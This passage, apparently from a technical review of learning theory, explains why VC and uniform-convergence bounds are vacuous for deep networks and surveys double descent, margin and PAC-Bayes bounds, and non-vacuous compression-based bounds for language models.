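Better constants would not help. If the parameters are spread evenly over the ten layers, the explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 120 million on the VC dimension. Their digit-reading construction gives a network with eight layers and a million parameters that shatters about 10.9 million points. A learner with 50,000 examples sees fewer than one in 200 of those points, so by the no-free-lunch argument there is a source on which its expected error is at least about 0.498. No valid distribution-free bound for that network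 could therefore guarantee an error much lower than guessing.

That network is unusual because more than 900,000 inputs feed a single unit, and an ordinary image classifier of the same size may have a smaller VC dimension. The difference would matter only if the VC dimension were about 20,000 times smaller, because √(d/m) does not fall to 0.1 until d is 500.

Counting the networks that finite-precision parameters can represent gives no better bound. With 32-bit parameters, there are at most 2^32,000,000 networks of this shape, and the finite-class formula gives an ε of about 15 for 50,000 images. With that many images, ε falls below one half only for networks with fewer than about 1,100 parameters. Large networks still often classify new images well, so their success must depend on something these bounds leave out.

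### A language model

A language model learns from far more data. Suppose, for illustration, that one has W = 10 billion parameters and L = 40 layers and trains on 10 trillion tokens, in sequences of 10,000. The calculation treats the model as answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether the next token is a particular word. WL is then 400 billion. If every token counted as an independent example, √(WL/m) would be 0.2, which looks almost useful.

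The result is much less promising once the logarithm is included. The factor log2(TW) is about 47 here and raises the figure to about 1.4, even with the hidden constant set to 1.

Tokens are also not independent draws. Neighbouring tokens share a sentence, an author and a subject, and the text may repeat whole passages. In the theorem of Yang and colleagues, each example is a whole sequence, so the 10 trillion tokens make one billion examples. √(WL/m) is then 20 without the logarithm and about 140 with it. Even a billion is too high a count if the sequences come from the same books or websites, just as 10,000 pictures of 500 fish count as 500 examples.

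A sequence contains many predictions, so it might count as more than one example if we knew how quickly the dependence between tokens fades with distance. Young could estimate the equivalent for satellite images. In this illustration, the bound would be vacuous even if all 10,000 tokens of every sequence were counted as independent.

The bound for softmax attention is also very loose. Dooley and colleagues use it to derive a generalization bound of order n²/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors, for N training sequences of length n. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, this is a million divided by √N, so N would have to exceed a trillion for the bound to fall below 1, even without the constant, which depends on the size of the transformer.

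## Can uniform convergence explain why deep networks generalize?

Large networks often classify new images well even though their VC bounds are vacuous. Uniform convergence could still explain this if training reaches only a small subset of the rules that an architecture can represent, and if this smaller class has a low enough capacity for a useful bound.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by training the same networks on the real labels of CIFAR10 and on random labels, which contain nothing to learn. They did not adjust the training procedure between the two. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. With the real labels, every network in the table fitted all the training images.

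| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

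Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels. With real labels and the same settings, it classified 59.8 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

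A distribution-free bound must also hold when the labels are random. With random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of 0.90 between its true error and its training error. Any valid distribution-free bound on the gap, for the rules that this training procedure can reach from 50,000 examples, is therefore at least about 0.90. The architecture, the training procedure and the number of examples were the same with the real labels, so a bound that depends only on these is also at least about 0.90 there, although the gap was only 0.14.

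With random labels, all rules are equally bad, so the estimation error is zero. The experiment instead rules out the usual way to bound estimation error, which is to bound the gap between training and test error.

A bound for the real source alone does no better if it covers the whole class. A network that can memorize random labels can presumably also fit a batch of 25,000 images with their real labels together with a second batch of 25,000 with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks fitted every mixture of real and random labels they tried. Judged by the real labels, the resulting rule has an error rate of 0 on the first batch and 1 on the second, so its true error must differ from one of these by at least one half. Since both batches come from the same source, for at least half of all samples of 25,000 images, some rule in the class has a true error that differs from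 its sample error by one half or more.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2m + n weights can fit any labels on any m distinct points in n dimensions. The proof projects the points onto a line, where they remain distinct, and gives each point a hidden unit that switches on just before it on the line. Only the first unit is on at the first point, only the first two at the second, and so on. One can then choose the output weights in order, setting each so that the network's output is correct at its point. For 50,000 CIFAR10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

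An explicit penalty for capacity doesn't explain the results either. Random cropping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. Weight decay stopped Alexnet from fitting random labels, but the other networks trained on CIFAR10 still fitted them.

Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that this argument applies only to a class fixed in advance, which includes every rule that training could reach with any labels, however improbable. A bound could instead depend on some property of the learned rule that is small after training on real labels and large after training on random ones. The size of the weights is an obvious candidate.

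### A second descent

Textbooks draw the true error as a U-shaped curve, which falls as capacity increases and then rises as the learner starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve to much larger classes. Their simplest model was a network with fixed random weights in its first layer, so training adjusted only the N output weights. They trained it by least squares on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. When several settings of the weights fitted the data equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

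The test error first followed the U. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the network could just fit every training example and was useless as a classifier. As N increased further, the error fell below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern double descent. They also found it in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in networks with one hidden layer whose weights were all trained. For one of these networks, with ten outputs and 4,000 training images, the error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, one for each output on each image.

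They attribute the second descent to the norm of the weights. At the peak, the network has barely enough weights to fit the data, so it has to put large weights on features that have little to do with the digits. With more features, many settings of the weights fit the data, and the smallest norm among them is lower. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm of the fitted weights was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was also visibly smoother.

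Linear regression shows the effect in a formula. Suppose a learner predicts a number from p inputs, the inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers contain noise with variance σ². Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, calculate the expected squared error of the best rule that fits all n training examples exactly:

σ² (p − 1) / (p − 1 − n).

With 100 examples, the lowest possible error for a learner that fits the noisy examples exactly is 101σ² for p = 102, 2.0σ² for p = 200 and 1.1σ² for p = 1,000, even if the learner knows the source. The formula also implies that more data can hurt such a learner. With 200 inputs, the lowest possible error rises from 1.3σ² at 50 examples to 22σ² at 190, because the larger sample brings the learner closer to the peak in error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect and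 notes that it also appears in experiments with deep networks.

*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reviews those experiments, which trained ResNet18 networks, a standard image architecture, on CIFAR10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data. The experimenters had first made 15 per cent of the training labels wrong. Double descent appeared both as the networks became wider and as training went on.

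According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), double descent in deep networks is strongest with added label noise and weaker if training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It is also not unique to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades before Belkin and colleagues and shows it in a linear model.

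Double descent refutes both the U-shaped curve as a general law and the textbook warning, quoted by Belkin and colleagues, that a rule with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". It is consistent with the VC inequality, which is only an upper bound. For a yes-or-no question, the network with N random features classifies using a half-space in N dimensions, so its VC dimension is about N. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error exceeds 1 once the VC dimension passes about 230, far below its value at the peak in test error. Beyond that point, test error can rise or fall without violating the bound.

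The theory is a poor guide to choosing among these networks. If SRM were applied to them in order of N, its penalty would rule out every network beyond the peak, including the most accurate ones.

### Double descent in VC terms

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reply that the mistake lies in ordering the classes by N. They start from a result of Vapnik's for linear rules with weights w, applied to data inside a sphere of radius 1. The capacity of such rules is at most

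min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights. For small N, the second term is the smaller one, and capacity grows with N. Past the peak the norm is the smaller term, and it shrinks as N grows. Capacity therefore falls during the second descent, and so does the bound.

They also used a bound that falls at the faster rate d/m when the training error is zero, as in the realizable case. They tested the idea on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, using random features and two ways of fitting the output weights. When computed with the measured norm, the bound followed the rise and fall of the test error. Corrupting the labels increased the norm and flattened the second descent, and the best small network then did better than the large ones.

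This explains the shape of the curve well, but it's weaker as a guarantee. The theorem requires the class to be fixed before the data arrive, but Lee and Cherkassky took the norm from the trained network. SRM could fix this with a list of classes of increasing norm, though the bound would be somewhat larger. Lee and Cherkassky also replaced the theorem's constants with smaller ones that they consider realistic. For a capacity of 10 and 800 examples, their formula gives 0.20, while the theorem's constants give 0.32.

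Lee and Cherkassky bound the capacity of rules that must separate the points by a margin. This differs from the VC dimension of half-spaces, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights, because shrinking all the weights of a half-space changes none of its labels. They conclude that classical theory can fully explain generalization in deep networks, but their calculation works only because the first layer is fixed. They concede that no formula for the capacity is known for networks in which every layer learns.

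### Bounds that grow with the data

Other researchers had already derived bounds for deep networks from the norms of each layer's weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how these bounds change with the number of training examples. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one example at a time, until the networks classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly by a fixed margin.

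The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), so ten times as many images cut it by a factor of about 2.7. Over the same range, the distance between the trained weights and their random starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4. The product of the layers' norms, which also appears in the bounds, grew roughly in proportion to m. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator grew faster, so the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, or by a factor of nearly five for ten times the data.

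A bound can be far too large and still be informative if it falls when the error falls. Even the old bounds based on the number of parameters shrink as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. The norm-based bounds grew as the error fell, at least in this setting, although Nagarajan and Kolter report that they behaved better when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether any description of the class could work, rather than looking for a better norm. They considered the smallest class one could use, which contains only the rules that the training procedure returns on typical samples from one source.

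### A mirrored sample

Their first example is a linear rule, which the river camera can illustrate. Suppose a small part of each picture shows the passing object and a much larger part shows ripples on the water. The object alone determines the label, which is +1 for a seabass and −1 for anything else. The ripples are D independent Gaussian numbers, each with mean zero and variance 32/D, where D is much larger than m, the number of pictures.

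Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step, which adds up the training pictures, each multiplied by its label. The rule then gives every picture a score, and the sign of the score is its answer. Nagarajan and Kolter chose the size of the object's signal so that it always contributes 4 to the score in the right direction. The ripples contribute different amounts to old and new pictures:

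- **On a training picture**, the weights contain a copy of that picture's own ripples. Multiplying the copy by the original gives the sum of D squares, which is about 32, again in the right direction. The total is about 36.
- **On a new picture**, the ripples have nothing to do with the weights. They contribute a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(m/D), which is 0.32 if D is 10,000 times m. The total is about 4, and the answer is almost certainly right.

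The rule therefore makes no training mistakes and has a true error close to zero. But if we flip the sign of all D ripple numbers in every training picture and leave the object and label unchanged, the ripples contribute −32, the total is about −28, and the rule gets every altered picture wrong.

The mirrored sample is exactly as probable as the original because a Gaussian number is as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform bound may fail on a share δ of all samples, but it must hold for every rule in the class on every other sample. If δ is at most one quarter, the bound fails on at most a quarter of the samples, and at most another quarter have a mirror image on which it fails. The bound therefore holds on both the sample and its mirror image in at least half of the cases. The rule learned from such a sample is in the class. Its true error is close to 0 and its error on the mirrored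 sample is 1, so the bound on the gap between them must be close to 1.

The uniform convergence bound stays large even though every rule in the class has a tiny true error. Removing more rules doesn't help, because the bound would then no longer cover the rule that training produces. A bound based on the weight norm does no better, because the norm grows like √m as more noise accumulates in the weights, which cancels the √m in the denominator.

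Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with no dimensions reserved for noise. The points lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label depended on which sphere a point was on. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on m examples, for m from about 4,000 to 65,000, and its test error fell roughly as 1/√m. They then rescaled each training point to lie on the other sphere and switched its label. The new points had the same distribution as ordinary examples, but the network misclassified all of them.

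A picture of the boundary showed why. The network had learned roughly the right sphere between the two, but the boundary bent around each training point far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. A random new point is almost never that close to a training point, so the bends hardly affect the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small fluctuations, which make uniform convergence fail but add little to the true error. Their evidence for the spheres is an experiment with a trained network, not a proof, and they note that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularization.

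### Which direction of the gap matters?

A rule with a low true error can have a high error on the mirrored sample. To bound the true error of a chosen rule, however, we need to guard against the opposite case, where the true error is much higher than the training error. Bartlett and Long raise this objection, as do Zhou and colleagues. No rule in Nagarajan and Kolter's smallest class has a large true error, so the true error never exceeds the training error by much, and a one-sided bound would hold.

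A one-sided bound would hold trivially for this class. We know that its rules have low true errors only from a direct analysis of the training procedure, which already explains why the procedure generalizes. A useful one-sided argument would have to start from a property that we can establish without knowing the true errors. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but that existing proof techniques in effect bound the gap in both directions. Later replies looked for ways to keep uniform convergence and avoid the mirrored sample.

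### Bounding a nearby rule

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned rule. If h is the learned rule and q the substitute, then

true(h) − train(h) = [true(h) − true(q)] + [true(q) − train(q)] + [train(q) − train(h)].

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. In the ripple example, q could be the learned rule with all the ripple weights set to zero. This q has few parameters, so the middle bracket is small. The last bracket is zero because neither rule makes training mistakes, and the first is small because the ripples hardly affect new pictures.

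Nagarajan and Kolter had noticed that the rule without ripples has a good bound, but objected that this doesn't fully explain why the original rule generalizes. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains only part of the gap and that other arguments are needed for the rest.

They also give a recipe for finding a substitute when nobody can identify the noisy weights. In their example, an artificial learner must decide whether at most half the bits in a string of, say, 100 are ones. It answers correctly except on strings that are missing from the sample but whose opposite, with every bit flipped, is in it. With 1,000 training strings, its true error is at most 1,000 in 2^100. But if we flip every training string and its label, the learner gets practically all of them wrong, so uniform convergence fails as before. The rules this learner can produce have a VC dimension of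 at least 1,000, so the VC bound is vacuous too.

The substitute learner replaces the first 20 bits of each training string with new random bits, trains again, and averages over all possible replacements. The flipped version of a training string then matches a stored opposite in only about one in a million draws. The average true error stays the same because the altered sample has the same distribution as the original. Their formula then bounds the original learner's average gap at 1.4 per cent.

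The substitute has to discard some information about the training data, but not all of it. If it discards none, it is the original rule and uniform convergence fails. A substitute that no longer depends on the data doesn't help either, because the equation then reduces to the gap equaling itself. Negrea and colleagues also found a substitute to use in linear regression, the rule that the learner would have found if the training values had contained no noise. This works in theory, but people working with real pictures don't know which labels are wrong.

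### Bounding only the rules that fit

The work on linear regression matters because it covers noisy data. If a rule fits noisy examples exactly, its training error is zero but its true error is at least the noise level, so the gap between them cannot vanish. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress this point in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, and use "benign interpolation" for cases in which a rule fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new data. To explain such a case, a bound has to come close to the noise level itself, not just within a constant factor of it.

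Zhou and colleagues studied regression with a few useful inputs and very many junk inputs, each with a tiny variance. The learner picks the smallest-norm rule that fits all the training examples. As the sample grows, its squared error approaches σ², the lowest possible, because the junk inputs absorb the noise in the training examples and their effects nearly cancel on new examples.

Here too, the usual form of uniform convergence fails. If we flip the sign of the junk inputs, the learned rule subtracts the noise it should add. Its predictions are then off by twice the noise, so its squared error on the mirrored sample is 4σ², while its true error is σ². The gap is therefore at least 3σ² for any class that contains the learner's typical rules. For the class of all rules whose norm is no larger than the learned rule's, the largest gap grows without limit.

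Zhou and colleagues then considered only rules that have a small norm and also fit the training data exactly. The mirrored sample no longer matters, because the learned rule does not fit it. If the norm may be up to α times the smallest possible, the largest true error among these rules approaches α²σ². For example, a rule whose norm is 10 per cent above the minimum has an error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This guarantee requires both the small norm and the exact fit.

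The bounds for the realizable case rely on the same condition. The difficulty is that Zhou and colleagues needed a leading factor of exactly 1. An earlier bound of this type applied to much more general data, but its leading factor was 200,000 times the cube of log m.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved such a bound for Gaussian inputs in general. If T is the total variance of the inputs and B the largest norm allowed, then every rule that fits all m examples has a squared error of at most about B²T/m. They also bounded the norm that a rule needs to fit the noise. Put together, the two results limit the error of the smallest-norm rule to about

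(σ + w√(T/m))²,

where w is the norm of the best rule. Here T need only cover the junk inputs, provided that the useful ones are few compared with m and the junk ones are numerous enough to absorb the noise. With σ = 0.5, w = 1 and T = 100, the limit is 0.36 for 10,000 examples and 0.26 for a million, and the lowest possible error is 0.25. Uniform convergence can therefore explain benign interpolation, at least for linear rules and Gaussian data.

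### What a bound can leave out

Bartlett and Long's own result seems to rule this out. They considered bounds on the excess error (the true error minus the lowest possible error) that depend only on the learned rule, the number of examples m and δ. The bounds had to be valid for a broad family of sources and not get much worse when the sample grows slightly. For any such bound, there are ordinary Gaussian sources on which the smallest-norm rule's excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, but the bound stays above a fixed constant at least half the time for most sample sizes.

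The proof compares a continuous source, where no input ever occurs twice, with a source that draws its inputs from a finite list whose length is proportional to the sample size. On the second source, many inputs occur exactly once in the sample. The smallest-norm rule memorizes their noisy values, and the same inputs recur in new examples, so the excess error stays above a constant. When an input occurs several times, the rule depends only on the average of its values. With a suitable choice of noise on the continuous source, the rules learned from the two sources therefore have the same distribution. A bound that depends only on the learned rule must be large on the second source to be valid there, so it is also large on the first, where the rule is nearly perfect.

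Bartlett and Long's result covers only bounds that do not use the training error, and the bound of Koehler and colleagues does use it. The training error is above zero on the finite list, because repeated inputs have different noisy values and no rule can match them all, whereas it is zero on the continuous source. Koehler and colleagues also bound the gap rather than the excess error, so their result is consistent with Bartlett and Long's.

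### Simplicity again

Many accounts now attribute benign interpolation to a tendency of training to select simple rules among those that fit the data. Belkin and colleagues describe their preference for the smoothest fitting function as a form of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a small norm or a short description is a property of one rule, not of a class. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single rule to good generalization, and argue that the word "simplicity" obscures an assumption that the preference suits the learning problem.

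Zhang and colleagues compared two linear methods that each chose the smallest-norm rule fitting the MNIST training data perfectly. One worked on the raw pixels, and the other worked on the output of filters that respond to edges and textures. The second rule had a larger norm (390 compared with 220) but half the test error (0.6 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent). The norm depends on how the inputs are represented, so it cannot be used to rank rules that use different representations.

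Koehler and colleagues' theorem partly answers the objection by connecting a small norm to a low error. But it concerns the whole class of small-norm rules that fit the data, and it requires Gaussian inputs. Its bound is close to the noise level only if the inputs have many weak directions and a few strong ones carry the signal. These are assumptions about the source, whereas a VC bound assumes only independent draws.

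## Which other measures of capacity give useful bounds for deep networks?

A VC bound depends on the problem only through the VC dimension of the class and the number of examples. To get smaller bounds for large networks, researchers have also used the actual pictures in the sample, how clearly a rule separates them, how large its weights are, or how far training moved the learner from a choice made in advance.

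### Fitting coin tosses

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random labels on the training pictures. Toss a fair coin for each picture, and write +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Write each rule's answers as +1 and −1 too, and multiply every answer by the coin for that picture. The rule that matches the coins best has the highest average product. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that highest average. It is 0 for a class with a single rule and 1 for a class that shatters the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

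true(h) ≤ train(h) + Rademacher complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

The class of all size cut-offs has a Rademacher complexity of about 0.016 on 10,000 pictures of different sizes. With probability at least 95%, no cut-off's true error exceeds its training error by more than 0.057, about half of what the VC formula gives. If every picture had the same size, the complexity would fall to 0.008, while the VC dimension would still be 1.

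Empirical Rademacher complexity, which is measured on the real data, still gives a vacuous bound for large networks. Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, so a class that contains every network their training can reach has a complexity close to 1. A useful bound needs a smaller class, such as networks with small weights.

### Margins and boosting

Most classifiers compute a score and predict the label from its sign. The margin on an example is the score multiplied by the correct label, so it is large and positive when the score is far from zero on the correct side. The fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way with every margin at least γ. If a class can fit random labels only with tiny margins, its fat-shattering dimension at larger γ is far below its VC dimension. Rescaling a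 half-space's weights changes its scores but not its predictions, so a margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, and bounds usually combine the two.

In the late 1990s, Peter Bartlett established bounds for neural networks that grow with the size of the weights rather than their number. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated the best later versions for ReLU networks after ordinary training and found them vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, in which such bounds grew as the error fell, also suggest that the bounds are of limited use for deep networks.

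Margin bounds have done better with boosting. AdaBoost, a method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, combines many weak rules into one vote. It starts with equal weights on the training pictures and calls a weak learner, a program that finds a rule slightly better than guessing for any weighting. Suppose there are ten pictures and the first rule, a cut-off, gets three wrong. AdaBoost gives this rule a voting weight of ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. It then raises the weight of each mislabelled picture from 1/10 to 1/6 and lowers the others to 1/14. The cut-off is no better than guessing on the new weights, so the next call has to produce a different rule. After T rounds, AdaBoost classifies a picture by the sign of the weighted vote.

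Adding voters raises the VC dimension, so a VC bound for the vote becomes looser as the number of voters T grows. A single cut-off that may point in either direction has VC dimension 2. The output of a vote among 99 such cut-offs can change 99 times as size increases, so the class of these votes shatters 100 sizes.

The bound that Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, proves does not contain T. Let γ be the weak learner's advantage, meaning that its rule has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ for every weighting of the sample, and let d be the VC dimension of the individual voters. If AdaBoost runs for at least ln(m)/γ² rounds, its true error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

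d ln(mγ²/d) / (mγ²) + ln(1/δ) / m.

If we scale the voting weights to add up to 1, the vote has a margin above γ/2 on every training picture after that many rounds. The proof then uses the fact that a weighted average of rules can't match coin tosses better than the best single rule in it. The class of all weighted averages, with any number of voters, therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of voters.

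Suppose some vote has these margins but a true error above ε. Høgsgaard draws a ghost sample of only about εm/2 pictures and considers the rare event that the vote gets all of them wrong. In the pooled sample, the vote separates the ghost pictures from the training pictures by at least γ/2 in margin. If votes could pick out every subset of some k pictures in this way, their Rademacher complexity on those k pictures would be at least γ/4. But this complexity is at most of order √(d/k), so k is at most of order d/γ². By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, votes can pick out only a few of the possible ghost samples, and a random split of the pooled pictures is very unlikely to produce one of those few.

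Earlier work had found sources and weak learners that force AdaBoost's error up to this order, for a wide range of d, γ and m, so the bound is tight up to a constant. The logarithm is AdaBoost's own handicap, much like the one that ERM can suffer in the realizable case, since a different boosting algorithm avoids it. (The idea for the proof came out of exchanges with the language model ChatGPT 5.5, which Høgsgaard credits with a significant contribution.)

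The constants are again large. For d = 2 and γ = 0.1, the first term without constants is 0.08 at 10,000 examples, after about 920 rounds. Including the factors in the proof and setting its one unspecified constant to 1 gives a bound of about 3.5 at 10,000 examples and 0.07 at a million.

### Weighting the rules

The bound for single rules with weights fixed in advance also has a version for rules that make training mistakes. If P(h) is the weight of rule h and the weights add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

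true(h) ≤ train(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that this is the ordinary bound for a finite class if all rules have equal weight. With unequal weights, the bound can be small even for a huge class, as long as the learned rule has a large weight.

Compression bounds set each network's weight P(h) by file size. If a decoding program fixed in advance can rebuild the network from a file of C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. Storing a million parameters at full precision gives no better bound than counting the networks did. With 50,000 images and no training mistakes, a bound of 0.1 requires a file of only about 1,400 bits, or less than 180 bytes. Researchers therefore train networks in a form that compresses well. For example, they choose a random starting point and a few random directions in advance,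 then adjust only how far the parameters move along each direction, so the file has to store only those distances. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2022 to bound the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR10 at 16.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for guessing.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, replace the single learned rule with a probability distribution over rules. In a simple form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

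true(Q) ≤ train(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

- **P**, the prior, is a distribution over rules that the project must fix before seeing the data. It need not be a good guess about the right answer, because a bad prior makes the bound loose but not false.
- **Q**, the posterior, is a distribution that the project may choose after training in any way it likes.
- **train(Q)** and **true(Q)** are the average training error and true error of a rule drawn at random from Q.
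- **KL(Q‖P)**, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over rules drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable the rule is under Q than under P.
- **ln(m/δ)** is the price of the guarantee holding for all Q at once with probability 1 − δ, and it is small.

For a network, P and Q are usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have the same standard deviation s in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart, then KL(Q‖P) = D²/(2s²), a formula that does not include the number of weights. With D = 10, s = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the divergence is 5,000 and the square root is 0.22. If half as much noise in the weights is enough to cause training mistakes, s falls to 0.05 and the square root doubles to 0.45. The bound is therefore smaller for "flat" solutions, whose training error barely changes when the weights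 are disturbed. When the training error is near zero, a sharper form of the theorem reduces the 0.22 to less than 0.10, much as the VC bound improves in the realizable case.

Dziugaite and Roy used this theorem to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained a network in the usual way on a two-class version of MNIST. Starting from the trained weights, they adjusted the centre of Q and the noise on each weight to minimize the bound. The bounds were between 16 and 22 per cent for several architectures. By contrast, they noted, a VC-type bound for MNIST is vacuous once the first layer has 72 units.

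The result applies to a randomized network, which draws new weights from Q for every prediction. It is also much weaker than the bound from a test on held-out data, which put the error at no more than about 3 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy accepted that they could not fully explain how well the networks generalize, but they showed that the theory can give a nontrivial guarantee.

A PAC-Bayes bound depends heavily on the choice of prior. *Information on trajectories* (2026) applies one such bound to the last layer of a deep network whose held-out error is 0.078. The bound is 41.7 with the prior centred on zero weights and 0.153 with the prior centred on weights reached by earlier training. The second bound is valid only if those weights were trained on data not used to compute the bound. In that case it works much like a validation-set estimate, because the remaining data hardly change the weights.

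Other bounds move the calculation away from the weights. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) uses a prior over possible sources of data. For a network with 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 0.82 per cent, its bound is 8.78 per cent, compared with 947 per cent for an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the weights. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) combines the held-out error of a nearest-neighbour rule on the network's internal representation with a measure of how often that rule and the network agree. Like the substitute rules of Negrea and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour rule is easier to analyse than the network.

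### Language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one independent example and trained GPT-2 models in a highly compressible form. These models often wrote ungrammatical text. The bound was vacuous for a GPT-2 model that they trained normally and compressed only afterwards.

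Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, instead of each document, as a data point. Tokens are not independent, but the proof requires only that, given the preceding text, the difference between a token's loss and its expected loss averages to zero. With trillions of tokens, useful bounds require much less compression, and rounding the weights of trained models to a few bits was enough. The table lists bounds on how often a model's first choice for the next token is wrong, compared with 99.99 per cent of the time for random guessing.

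| Model | Parameters | What the bound covers | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained in compressed form | 124 million | new documents | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, trained in compressed form | 849 million | new documents | 96.5% |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 124 million | new next tokens in old contexts | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, rounded after training | 774 million | new next tokens in old contexts | 89.5% |
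| LLaMA2, rounded to 2 bits | 7 billion | new next tokens in old contexts | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, rounded to 2 bits | 70 billion | new next tokens in old contexts | 58.3% |

The last four bounds cover only how well the model would predict newly drawn next tokens for the contexts already in the data set. A model that failed on every new context could still satisfy them. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts have many possible next tokens, so memorizing is not enough, and that for GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity closely tracks accuracy on other tasks.

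The bounds for rounded models get worse as the models grow. At two bits per parameter, the complexity term for LLaMA2 on 1.2 trillion tokens is about 6 percentage points for 7 billion parameters and 20 for 70 billion. The larger model fits the data better, but not by enough to offset the larger complexity term.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds for models whose training data grows with their size, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is common when developers want the best model for a given amount of computing. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 and the bound is about 3.8, while guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. The bound improved with size for the Pythia models,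 a family with public training data. The guarantee again applies to a rounded and slightly altered model on contexts from the training data.

Fine-tuning is easier to cover because the file only has to describe the change to a fixed base model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They trained a strong model without restrictions, then trained a second one to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers. The bound depends on the size of the final update, not on how the learner found it. If that update takes 100 bits and there are 10,000 training prompts, the guaranteed accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the training accuracy.

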